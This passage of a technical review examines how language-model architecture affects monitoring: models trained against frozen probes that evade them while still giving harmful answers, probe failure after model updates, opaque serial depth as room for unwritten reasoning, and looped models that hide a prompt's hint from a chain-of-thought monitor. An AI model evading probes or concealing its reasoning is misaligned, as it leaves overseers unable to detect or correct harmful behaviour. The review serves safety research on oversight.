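where *s* is the probe's score and a positive score means harmful or dishonest. The first term reaches zero once every score is at or below −1. The second limits how far the model's answers to ordinary requests can change. Some runs used a single linear probe, and others used a group of 16 probes, any one of which could raise the alarm.

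The team compared three ways of handling the probes during training. Frozen probes never changed. Updated probes were trained further from their current weights after every change to the model. Retrained probes were trained from scratch each time.

Models trained against frozen probes did what Mowshowitz feared. The probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers, and their score on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted together onto the side that the probe treated as safe. A new probe could still separate the two kinds of text about as well as before.

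Updating the probes prevented this evasion. Harmful answers became much less common, and the models kept at least 95% of their original performance on general tests. Retraining the probes from scratch worked about as well, so refitting them mattered more than the method used. On a test that pressures models to contradict their own stated beliefs, Qwen3's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with a group of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear ones.

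The trained models did not always improve in the intended way. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. At most 1% of responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals, and a large share of responses were garbled text, especially from Mistral. The honesty training did not have this side effect.

The team trained new linear probes on the finished models to check whether the models could still be monitored. The table shows the probes' AUROCs on held-out labelled examples.

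| Model tested | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3 14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against one updated linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training against 16 updated nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

These results are good evidence that training against a probe does not necessarily destroy the information it reads, but weaker evidence that the trained models hide nothing. The new probes classified answers from existing datasets, so a high AUROC shows that the model still represents harmful text differently when processing it. The table does not measure whether the probes catch the lies the trained model still tells, which a safety team would want to know. The dishonesty probes also did much worse on data from the honesty test than on data like their training examples, with an AUROC of 0.73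 before training and 0.72 or 0.69 afterwards.

The training was also brief, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. Longer or stronger training pressure might change a model in ways that updated probes cannot detect, and the team leaves that question open. Earlier studies they review found that training on probe scores sometimes produced honesty and sometimes evasion, depending on probe quality, the training method and how far the model was allowed to drift.

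A more basic problem for a collapsed model is that every signal in the study was already readable before training. The team showed that a signal can survive training, but a lab with a collapsed model needs training to create or restore one. Even Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the collapsed Llama 3.1 8B, had a harmfulness signal as strong as Mistral's before training.

### Signals that move when a model is updated

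A monitor can also fail because training changes the signal it relies on. In the runs with updated probes, the direction that best separated harmful from harmless text rotated by up to about 90 degrees, so a probe fitted before training would have been nearly useless afterwards.

Ordinary maintenance can have a milder version of this effect. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that the model ought to refuse. Duan then froze the probes and applied up to twelve common updates to each model. The updates were either forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, or fine-tuning with small added weights. Testing six layers and five versions of each probe gave 2,520 comparisons.

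| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% of cases | None |
| Fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning a quantised model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage depended on what the probe was built to detect. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal probes. An outdated probe still produces scores, so a lab would not notice such a failure unless it retested the probe.

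Duan then trained new probes on the updated models. In 42 cases, these recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the updates had mostly moved the signals rather than erased them. Duan also made the old probes work again without new labels, by running the original and updated models on the same prompts and learning a mapping that converts the new activations into the old ones. In a separate set of 216 cases, this repaired all 111 that needed it. The criterion was lenient, since a case counted as repaired if it regained half of what it had lost or rose above 0.70, but the probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, against 0.855 originally.

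This repair would not help with observability collapse. If the mapping is linear, the old probe's score on a converted activation is

*w* · (*Ax*) + *b* = (*A*ᵀ*w*) · *x* + *b*

which is just another linear probe on the new activation *x*. The repair saves the cost of labelling data, but it cannot find anything that the best new linear probe would miss. Carmichael trained new probes for every model, so the low scores of the collapsed ones do not come from outdated probes.

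### When a different architecture would still help

A lab that sees a monitor's performance fall should therefore start by training a new probe. If the new probe works, the signal has moved, and retraining probes is much less work than changing the architecture. If it fails, the lab can try more data and a small neural network, which take little effort, although they did not help with the collapsed models. For invented facts and other errors that show in the text, Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that the lab can use a second model as the monitor.

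The case for a different architecture is strongest when the lab needs to know about the model's own processing, such as whether a hint caused its answer or whether it is pursuing a hidden aim. Another model reading its output may be unable to infer this. If new probes can't detect it either, the lab has to change the model, by training it further or by starting again with a different design.

Further training would cost much less, but nobody seems to have tried it on a collapsed model. Researchers could fine-tune Pythia 1.4B to make Carmichael's signal readable, then measure the signal with new probes on unseen documents. They would also have to check that perplexity had not risen and that the model had not simply become worse at expressing its own uncertainty. If the score rose above 0.21 without either problem, a lab could repair this kind of loss after training, and the fourth premise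 would fail for Carmichael's signal. If fine-tuning failed on several collapsed models but strengthened the signal in similarly sized models that had not collapsed, labs would have a good reason to avoid the designs that collapse under their own training recipe. Even then, they would need to run the same test on a signal such as deception before using the results to choose a frontier model's architecture.

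## Depth, model size and reasoning in readable text

The argument from depth concerns a different monitor, one that reads a model's written reasoning. A model with more layers can carry out more steps without writing them down, so adding layers may leave the monitor with less to read. This argument starts from the paths that information can take through a transformer, which anyone who knows the design can work out.

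### Why long reasoning has to be written down

Suppose a model must apply 100 operations to a number, each using the result of the one before, and assume for simplicity that one layer can perform one operation. A model with 32 layers can then complete 32 operations while it computes a token. Attention doesn't lengthen the chain, because a head in layer 10 can read only what earlier positions had computed by the time they reached layer 10. To continue past layer 32, the model must write an intermediate result as a token and read it back in at the first layer. It has to do this at least three times to finish.

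A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel, but not more steps in a row. Some tasks need fewer steps than they seem to. Adding 100 numbers one at a time takes 99 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, takes only seven. Other tasks probably have no such shortcut. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) cites a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, which implies that shallow computations of reasonable size cannot solve certain planning problems. A model with few layers should therefore struggle to do much planning without writing out its reasoning.

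A written token can also carry far less information than the vector inside the model. Google's Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so one token carries at most 18 bits. The model's internal vector has 1,152 entries of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits in total. This limit doesn't guarantee readable text, since a model could in principle learn a private code. The main reason to expect readable text is that the model first learned to use these tokens by predicting human writing.

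### How to measure opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how many steps a model can take between tokens, because designers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead borrow a measure called circuit depth. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, or gates, each of which either combines two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, for example) or applies a function to one number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output:

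depth(*f*) = minimum, over circuits that compute *f*, of the longest path

Only circuits of reasonable size count. Otherwise, any model would look shallow, because an astronomically large table could list the right output for every input.

Opaque serial depth applies this measure to the computation between points that people can interpret. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens. A 10,000-token response takes a very long computation, but its opaque serial depth is only the serial depth of computing one token.

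Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. If a hidden unit's result is negative, the unit outputs zero instead.

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight (1), replace negatives (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply by weights (1), add four numbers (2), replace negatives (1) | 4 |
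| Output | Multiply by weights (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Adding four numbers takes two gates in a row because the circuit can add them in pairs. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂*n* gates in a row, rounded up. Making a layer wider therefore adds very little depth, while adding another layer adds the full depth of that layer.

Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest possible circuit for a large model, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, 6,206 for the 4B model, 8,754 for the 12B model and 11,662 for the 27B model, each at its maximum text length. The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but its depth bound is only 2.6 times as high.

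They also released a program that computes a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. Its results for Gemma 3 were 27% to 29% higher than the hand calculations because it misses some ways of shortening the circuit. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The figure for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token, is 11,268. The mixture-of-experts figure is for texts of only 512 tokens, which lowers it slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. A lab can therefore add capacity through experts without adding much depth.

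Designs that let information bypass the text make a much larger difference. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the width, *T* the number of tokens and *R* the number of reasoning steps. The last column shows how depth grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Design | Path that avoids readable text | Growth in depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Up through the layers for one token | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
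| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along from token to token | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Continuous chain of thought | From the last layer back to the first at every reasoning step | *L* *R* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Permanent memory that stores activations | From one conversation into the next | No limit set by *L*, *T* or *D* |

A model with a continuous chain of thought feeds its final vector back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. With 1,000 such steps, it has 1,000 times the opaque depth of the same transformer reasoning in text.

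### A version that labs can compute before training

The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to judgement and suggest, for example, testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text. A lab could run such tests only after training. Researchers at Redwood Research propose a stricter rule that a lab can apply in advance. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, accept a model's output as an interpretable point if it meets three conditions:

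- The model first learned to produce this output by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Nobody has since added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens without a human meaning.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.

Sheffield and colleagues call the result NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. Without the third condition, a developer could translate a model's activations into English with a natural language autoencoder, feed the English back in and describe the system as reasoning in text. They would not count those explanations as interpretable points, because training rewards the autoencoder for encoding activations in them, and their words may no longer have their usual meaning.

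For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and a maximum text length of *S* tokens, the approximation is

NLS depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂*d*⌉ + ⌈log₂*S*⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Consider a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a maximum length of 131,072 tokens. Since 4,096 is 2¹² and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, its depth is 32 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 2,624.

This formula assumes a standard head size. A more general one includes the number of heads *h* and the width *m* of the feedforward network:

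NLS depth ≈ *L* · (3⌈log₂*d*⌉ + ⌈log₂(*d*/*h*)⌉ + ⌈log₂*m*⌉ + ⌈log₂*S*⌉ + 8)

It also gives 2,624 with 32 heads and a feedforward network four times as wide as the model. The table shows the effect of changing one feature at a time, and then of trading layers for width.

| Design | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 32 × 82 | 2,624 |
| Twice as many heads (64) | 32 × 81 | 2,592 |
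| Twice the text length (262,144) | 32 × 83 | 2,656 |
| Twice the width (8,192) | 32 × 86 | 2,752 |
| Twice as many layers (64) | 64 × 82 | 5,248 |
| Half the layers (16), with a width of 5,760 to keep about the same number of weights | 16 × 86 | 1,376 |

Doubling the layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width raises it by 5%. Extra heads lower the depth by about 1%, because each head then compares shorter vectors and has fewer numbers to add. A lab that wants to limit unwritten reasoning can therefore focus on the number of layers and largely ignore head count, though head count may matter for Carmichael's signal. The last row shows that a lab could nearly halve a model's depth without making the model smaller. The formula can't predict whether the shallower model would perform as well.

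Depth figures from the two research groups are not comparable. Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit values as a single gate, so one of their gates can replace several of Brown-Cohen's. Their detailed count for Gemma 3 1B gives a depth of 1,954, close to the approximation's 1,976, whereas the earlier paper gives 4,490. A company that reported a depth without naming the method could make its model look less than half as deep as a competitor's.

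NLS depth has grown slowly so far. Across open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights in use per token, so a model that uses ten times as many is about 1.8 times as deep. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that, if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. A lab can get the same doubling at once by running a model's layers twice for each token, as looped transformers do. The formula gives a 32-layer model looped twice almost the same depth as a 64-layer model that runs once. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, argues that the looped model is no harder to monitor in principle than the 64-layer one.

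### What the depth figure leaves out

Sheffield and colleagues deliberately made NLS depth insensitive to ordinary post-training, the stage in which a lab turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. This lets a lab compute the figure before training, but it also means the figure stays the same if reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning short, garbled or misleading. Two models with the same depth can therefore differ greatly in how much their reasoning reveals to a monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies one cause of such damage as training with a reward that doesn't match what the developer wants. The damage isn't inevitable, since OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability over two of its large reinforcement-learning runs.

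The measure can also count steps that have nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a repetitive procedure for rescaling a table of 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. With so few numbers and no learned weights, the procedure could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition. If they ignore the procedure, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

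Kimi-K3 has more depth per layer than a standard transformer because some of its layers use a form of attention that keeps a running summary of the text. Sheffield and colleagues consider this somewhat concerning for monitoring, though probably less so than reaching the same depth by stacking layers. An evaluator would therefore need to know where the depth comes from, since a single measure of depth cannot capture that difference.

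The way some looped models store information about earlier tokens raises another problem. A transformer caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Normally each layer reads only what the same layer stored, so information still can't move from a later layer to an earlier one. Some looped designs save memory by letting several passes share a cache slot. Suppose a model makes ten passes per token but has only five slots, so that pass six overwrites what pass one stored. At the next token, pass one reads what pass six stored for the previous token. Information can therefore return to an earlier pass at every token without going through the text. Over 1,000 tokens, this could allow a hidden chain of about 5,000 passes instead of ten, even if the visible text was only filler.

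A model that makes few passes per token can therefore still have a large opaque depth. NLS depth covers this case, and Sheffield and colleagues say it would grow in proportion to the number of tokens. But calculating it requires knowing how the cache works and considering the whole response rather than one token.

Other designs can more easily have low NLS depth and still be hard to monitor. A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. If only ordinary tokens pass between rounds, its NLS depth is low, though Sheffield and colleagues suspect its drafts would be harder to follow than a normal chain of thought. If it also passes vectors between rounds, as DiffusionGemma does, its depth is high.

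Low depth also limits only reasoning that takes many steps. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about the process a model followed from questions about what influenced its answer. A model may have to write out a long calculation and still omit that it favoured one answer because the user suggested it. Following a suggestion takes very few steps, so even a shallow model could do it without mentioning it. Planning a long sabotage operation probably takes many more, so depth is a more useful warning sign for that kind of behaviour. Redwood Research suggests that companies could also measure what their models can do without a chain of thought, which would test this ability directly.

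### Adding depth to a trained model

Researchers can change a looped model's depth without changing its weights. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, did this with two reasoning models from ByteDance's Ouro family, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights. Both models normally run their layers four times per token. The larger one has 48 layers, so each token goes through 192 layer passes. Wang and colleagues also ran both models with six and eight loops.

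In five of the eight tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it contained a condition that the model should take into account. A second language model read the reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged the guess or condition and relied on it. In the stress tests, the prompt also told the model to hide the influence of the guess or condition.

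The score allows for the fact that a model may reach the correct answer without help. Suppose it answers correctly 30% of the time without the guess and 60% of the time with it. Then at least half of the correct answers it gives with the guess depend on the guess. If the monitor flags 40% of all the correct answers given with the guess, the score is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. Scores are capped at 100%.

Scores fell in the stress tests for three tasks. The table shows the smaller model's results when it was prompted to conceal the guess.

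| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Shorter reasoning did not explain the falls, since responses were about as long at eight loops as at four, and changes in length did not correlate significantly with changes in the score. In one logic puzzle, at four loops the model referred repeatedly to the guess, at six it used the guess to check its own work, and at eight it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

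This is the most direct evidence that depth itself can make written reasoning less informative, but it has two weaknesses. First, Wang and colleagues ran each question only four times per condition, so their estimate of the guess's effect on a single question can change only in steps of 25 percentage points. Second, the extra loops brought little benefit. Across all eight tasks, the smaller model's average success rate in this stress test was 66.7% at four loops and 67.2% at eight. A lab would normally add depth to make a model more capable, and would train it at that depth. Such a model might rely more on unwritten reasoning than Ouro does, or it might learn to use the added depth for something else.

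Wang and colleagues also compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2 3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When the models were told to conceal the guess or condition, Nanbeige averaged 78.8%, while the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. The models differ in training and ability as well as architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping. But it shows that a looped model can be as easy to monitor as ordinary ones, and that differences in training can outweigh a moderate difference in depth.

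### Smaller models that think for longer

A lab can also choose how much of a model's ability comes from its size and how much from the length of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* examines this tradeoff using 13 evaluations with 24 task environments. Some evaluations add a hint to the prompt and test whether a monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Others test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took to solve a problem, or tell whether the model cheated.

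The main score, called g-mean², is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = (share of true cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it correctly leaves alone)

A monitor that flags 90% of the cases it should and leaves 80% of the rest alone scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it leaves none of the rest alone.

OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, making them deeper and wider as compute increased. It then trained every model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. OpenAI ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy the models were to monitor when they were equally capable. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the capability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor.

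The smaller model needs more compute to reach the same result. Suppose it has a quarter of the larger model's weights and so needs about a quarter of the compute per token. If it writes six times as many tokens to match the larger model, it uses about 1.5 times as much compute in total (6 × ¼). Its answers may also take longer to arrive, though OpenAI did not measure this.

A lab could instead spend that extra compute on letting the larger model think for longer. Longer reasoning generally makes a model easier to monitor, but OpenAI found that the larger model would still be harder to monitor than the smaller one, though it would perform slightly better. OpenAI calls what a lab gives up by choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax", and suggests that labs may have to accept it as they deploy models where mistakes are more serious.

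Another OpenAI study gives a further reason for this choice. OpenAI tested whether models can follow instructions about what their chain of thought should contain, because a model that can do this might also be able to hide its reasoning from a monitor. In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off at larger sizes. Control fell quickly when models reasoned for longer.

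The size experiment gives labs suggestive but inconclusive evidence about how deep and wide to make a model. OpenAI trained each size only once, and its medium model departed noticeably from the trend. Depth and width increased together, so the results can't show whether a wide, shallow model would be easier to monitor than a narrow, deep one of the same size. OpenAI also measured capability on the kinds of tasks it had used in training, and a small model that keeps up with larger ones on those tasks might fall behind on unfamiliar ones.

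The evaluations' hint tests can use only questions where the hint changes the model's answer often enough, and these questions differ from model to model. Two models' scores may therefore come from different questions, and sometimes from very few. Four months after OpenAI published the size comparison, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and a new filter that makes the hint tests less vulnerable to noise.

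The cheating tests can also mislabel honest work. They give a model coding tasks with limits that are supposed to be impossible to meet, and count any success as cheating. One task allowed 96 characters for a program whose reference solution took 1,317, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program in 93. The test would mark a monitor wrong for correctly reporting no cheating in that case. More capable models will find more of these solutions, so this mislabeling could make them look harder to monitor than they are.

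A more basic objection is that many of the tests don't involve misconduct. How well a monitor detects that a model used a hint or a particular theorem may be a poor guide to how well it detects sabotage. OpenAI accepts that it is unclear how well such neutral tests predict failures in real use.

### Whether the same shapes suit both monitors

The evidence on written reasoning favours fewer layers, and smaller models that think for longer. These choices might also keep activations readable. Sheffield and colleagues think that models with a lot of hidden reasoning will probably learn to reason in less human ways, for instance by following several lines of thought at once, which would make their activations harder to interpret. This is a prediction, and nobody seems to have measured the readability of both written reasoning and activations in the same set of models.

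Carmichael's scores don't follow depth. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same shape, so their opaque depth is nearly identical for texts of the same length, but the signal remains only in Mistral.

For a designer starting from Pythia 1.4B, whose activation signal has collapsed, recovering that signal can either help or hinder the aim of limiting opaque depth. The 1B model has a healthy observability score, and it has the same width but 16 layers instead of 24, so it has about two-thirds of the opaque depth. The 2.8B model also has a healthy score, but its 32 layers give it at least a third more opaque depth than the 1.4B model. Choosing a smaller model doesn't reliably help. Pythia 410M is less than half the size of the 1B model, but it has eight more layers and a collapsed signal. A lab that moved from the 1B to the 410M to make the written reasoning more informative could lose the activation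 signal and also allow more unwritten steps.

Researchers can look for a link between depth and readable activations by probing a looped model after each loop. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a looped model with only 2.3 million weights on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Linear probes detected the target perfectly after every loop, but so did probes on the model before this training and probes given only the input vectors. The probes could have been reading the leak from the input, so their success is not evidence that they found reasoning in the loops.

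The Ouro models would allow a better test. Researchers could apply Carmichael's protocol at four, six and eight loops, retraining the probes each time, and compare the scores with Wang and colleagues' results for written reasoning. The weights would stay the same, so a change in the best probe's score would come from the added loops. If activations stayed readable while the written reasoning became less informative, a lab could use activation monitoring to partly make up for the extra depth. If both got worse, extra depth would weaken both kinds of monitoring.

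## How labs choose depth, width and head count today

Labs choose a model's shape by predicting how well the model will perform and how much it will cost to run. The fullest public accounts of these choices come from Chinese companies that release their models' weights, and most of their stated reasons concern the cost of handling long texts. None of the reasons discussed below involves monitoring or interpretability, but the accounts still indicate how much performance a lab will give up for another goal.

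### From small trials to one large run

A frontier training run is too expensive to repeat with different shapes, so labs compare shapes in much smaller models. They rely on scaling laws, equations that predict how the loss falls as the model, the dataset or the amount of compute grows. A team trains each candidate design at several sizes, fits a curve to the losses and compares the curves at equal compute. It then estimates how fast the leading designs would run on its hardware and how much memory they would need, picks one, and trains it once at full size.

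Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, describes parts of this process in *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights. K2 uses eight of its experts (small feedforward networks) for each token, plus one that is always on. In small trials, Moonshot found that adding more experts lowered the loss, even though the compute per token stayed the same. A design with 384 experts needed 59% as much training compute as one with 64 experts to reach the same loss, and 87% as much as one with 256. Moonshot also tried 512 experts, but chose 384 because a larger number would have complicated the infrastructure.

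The trials were tiny compared with the final run. Those that Moonshot used to choose the number of attention heads took at most 9 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the usual unit of compute. A common estimate of training compute is six FLOPs per active weight per token, which for K2 gives

6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

or more than 3,000 times as much. Labs accept this leap because researchers have found loss to follow smooth trends over many orders of magnitude. Nobody has found such a trend for Carmichael's observability score, so small trials could not yet predict it in the same way.

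K2 kept the 61-layer depth of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from another Chinese company. Shaowei Liu, a Moonshot engineer, recalls that the team tested many alternatives to V3's architecture and that none beat it. K2 already had a new optimiser and far more weights, and the team didn't want to add a third untested change. It also wanted training and running costs to stay close to V3's. The team adjusted only a few settings, including the number of experts and heads.

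### How much shape affects performance

Early research suggested that labs could choose almost any reasonable shape. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied depth and width together so that the number of weights stayed about the same:

weights ≈ 12 × layers × width²

In Kaplan's experiments, a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on loss, and the number of heads also mattered little. For monitoring, however, the two models differ greatly, because Sheffield and colleagues' approximation gives the 48-layer model an opaque depth of about 3,400 and the 6-layer model about 470 at the 1,024-token text length used in the experiments.

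But a 3% difference in loss is not as small as it sounds, because loss also falls slowly as models grow. In the same study, doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by only about 5%. Loss was proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.076, so making up a 3% deficit takes

(1 / 0.97)^(1/0.076) ≈ 1.5

times as many weights. A lab that chose the shallow model would therefore need to make it about 50% larger to match the deep one.

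Later work has looked for the best model shape. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that the ideal ratio of width to depth depends on the kind of data. The ideal was about 5 for images and mathematics, at most a tenth of the ratio for language, which favors deeper and narrower models. A lab that cared mainly about mathematics might therefore have a performance reason to choose a deeper model, which allows more reasoning that isn't written down.

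For language, more recent evidence favours width. Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 transformers with between 17 million and 7 billion weights for *The Depth Delusion*. They estimate that a lab with ten times as much compute should make its model about 2.2 times as wide but only 1.3 times as deep. Adding layers beyond a certain depth, which rises with width, made the loss worse. Their 64-layer model with 6.38 billion weights had a loss 0.12 nats higher than their 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. The difference in size can explain only a little of this gap, since Kaplan's exponent implies that 7% fewer weights would raise the loss by about half a percent. In this comparison, choosing the shallower model would have given a lab both better predictions and about half the opaque depth.

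*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also finds an ideal shape, but one whose ratio of width to depth stays constant as models grow. The Pythia and GPT-3 families are close to it. Its scaling laws imply that the part of the loss due to a model's limited size has the form

size-related loss = *a* / width + *b* / depth

where *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from trained models. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) gives a possible reason for the second term, which is that most layers do similar work, so each extra layer refines the result a little.

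This formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of removing layers. At the best shape for a given number of weights, the width term is twice the depth term, so they can be written as 2 and 1. If a lab halves the layers and widens the model to keep the same number of weights, width grows by a factor of √2. The width term falls to 1.41 and the depth term rises to 2, so the total rises 14%, from 3 to 3.41. To get back to 3 without restoring the layers, the lab would have to double the original width, which would double the number of weights.

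| Layers kept | Rise in size-related loss at the same number of weights | Extra weights needed to undo the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4% |
| Two-thirds | 4% | 19% |
| Half | 14% | 100% |

Small changes in depth near the optimum have little effect on a model's loss, but large ones raise it substantially. Pythia 1.4B has 24 layers and Pythia 1B has 16. If 24 was the best depth, a lab that cut to 16 would need about 19% more weights to keep the same loss. If the original model was deeper than the ideal, as Fahim and Karim's 64-layer model seems to have been, removing layers would raise the loss less or even lower it. Labs can therefore consider other criteria when choosing depth, as long as they stay fairly close to the optimum.

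Speed narrows the choice further. A model's layers run one after another, so a deeper model of the same size usually takes longer to produce each token. This favours shallower models, which a lab would also choose to limit how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down.

### Why Kimi K2 has 64 heads

The number of attention heads in Moonshot's K2 is one of the few choices about a model's shape for which a lab has published both the benefit and the drawback. K2 has 64 heads. DeepSeek-V3 has 128, about twice its number of layers, because its designers wanted to make better use of memory bandwidth.

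Heads become expensive in long texts. To process a text, every head compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the work grows with

number of heads × (text length)²

while the work in the feedforward networks grows only in proportion to the length. Moonshot wanted K2 to act as an agent, which often means reading long documents and records of its own earlier actions. In a text of 128,000 tokens, going from 64 heads to 128 would have raised the compute needed to run the model by 83%. If the cost of the heads is proportional to their number, the 64 heads already account for about 83% of K2's compute at that length, and choosing 64 over 128 saves about 45% of the total.

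To measure how much the extra heads helped, Moonshot trained pairs of small models at four levels of compute. One model in each pair had as many heads as layers, and the other had twice as many heads. Doubling the heads lowered validation loss by 0.5% to 1.2%, which Moonshot decided was too little to justify the extra compute.

Liu adds a hardware reason. K2's larger number of experts meant that each processor had to read about 2.5 GB more weights when generating a response. Halving the heads more than offset this by removing about 5 GB of weights from the attention layers. The number of heads therefore depended partly on the number of experts and the processors Moonshot used. Moonshot could also have chosen a different number of heads if it had expected texts of a different length. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) compares loss with memory and compute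 use at lengths from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and finds that each additional head lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Moonshot thus accepted a slightly worse model in return for a large, measurable saving. A lab might accept a similar loss for better monitoring, but it would want to know how much monitoring would improve. Nobody has published an answer for K2's change in head count. The change hardly affects opaque depth, and its effect on what a probe can detect is unknown.

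### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

Reports from 2026 give similar reasons. The table compares the newer models with the ones discussed above.

| Model | Layers | Width | Heads | Total weights | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 7,168 | 128 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 61 | 7,168 | 64 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 4,096 | 64 | 284 billion | 13 billion |
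| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 | 128 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 7,168 | 96 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

DeepSeek more than doubled the total number of weights between V3 and V4-Pro without adding a layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the depth, width and number of heads of both V4 models, but the section containing these figures gives no reason for any of the three choices.

The same report explains the attention design at length. Ordinary attention becomes too slow and takes too much memory at a million tokens, so V4 compresses the keys and values it stores for earlier text. Some layers merge the keys and values of every 4 tokens into one entry. In V4-Pro, each new token then reads only the 1,024 entries that seem most relevant. Other layers merge the keys and values of every 128 tokens and read all the resulting entries. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much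 compute per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for stored keys and values.

DeepSeek also replaced the single residual stream with four parallel streams that each layer mixes. An earlier version had often made training unstable, so DeepSeek constrains the mixing with the rescaling procedure that gives V4-Pro its unusually high NLS depth. DeepSeek repeats the rescaling 20 times, which it calls "a practical value", and cites performance and stable training as its reasons for using the procedure.

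The four streams could also increase the amount of data needed to train probes. A linear probe that reads all of them takes in 28,672 numbers instead of 7,168. At the 350 training tokens per dimension that Carmichael normally uses, it would need about 10 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A team could save data by reading only part of the streams, but might then miss the signal.

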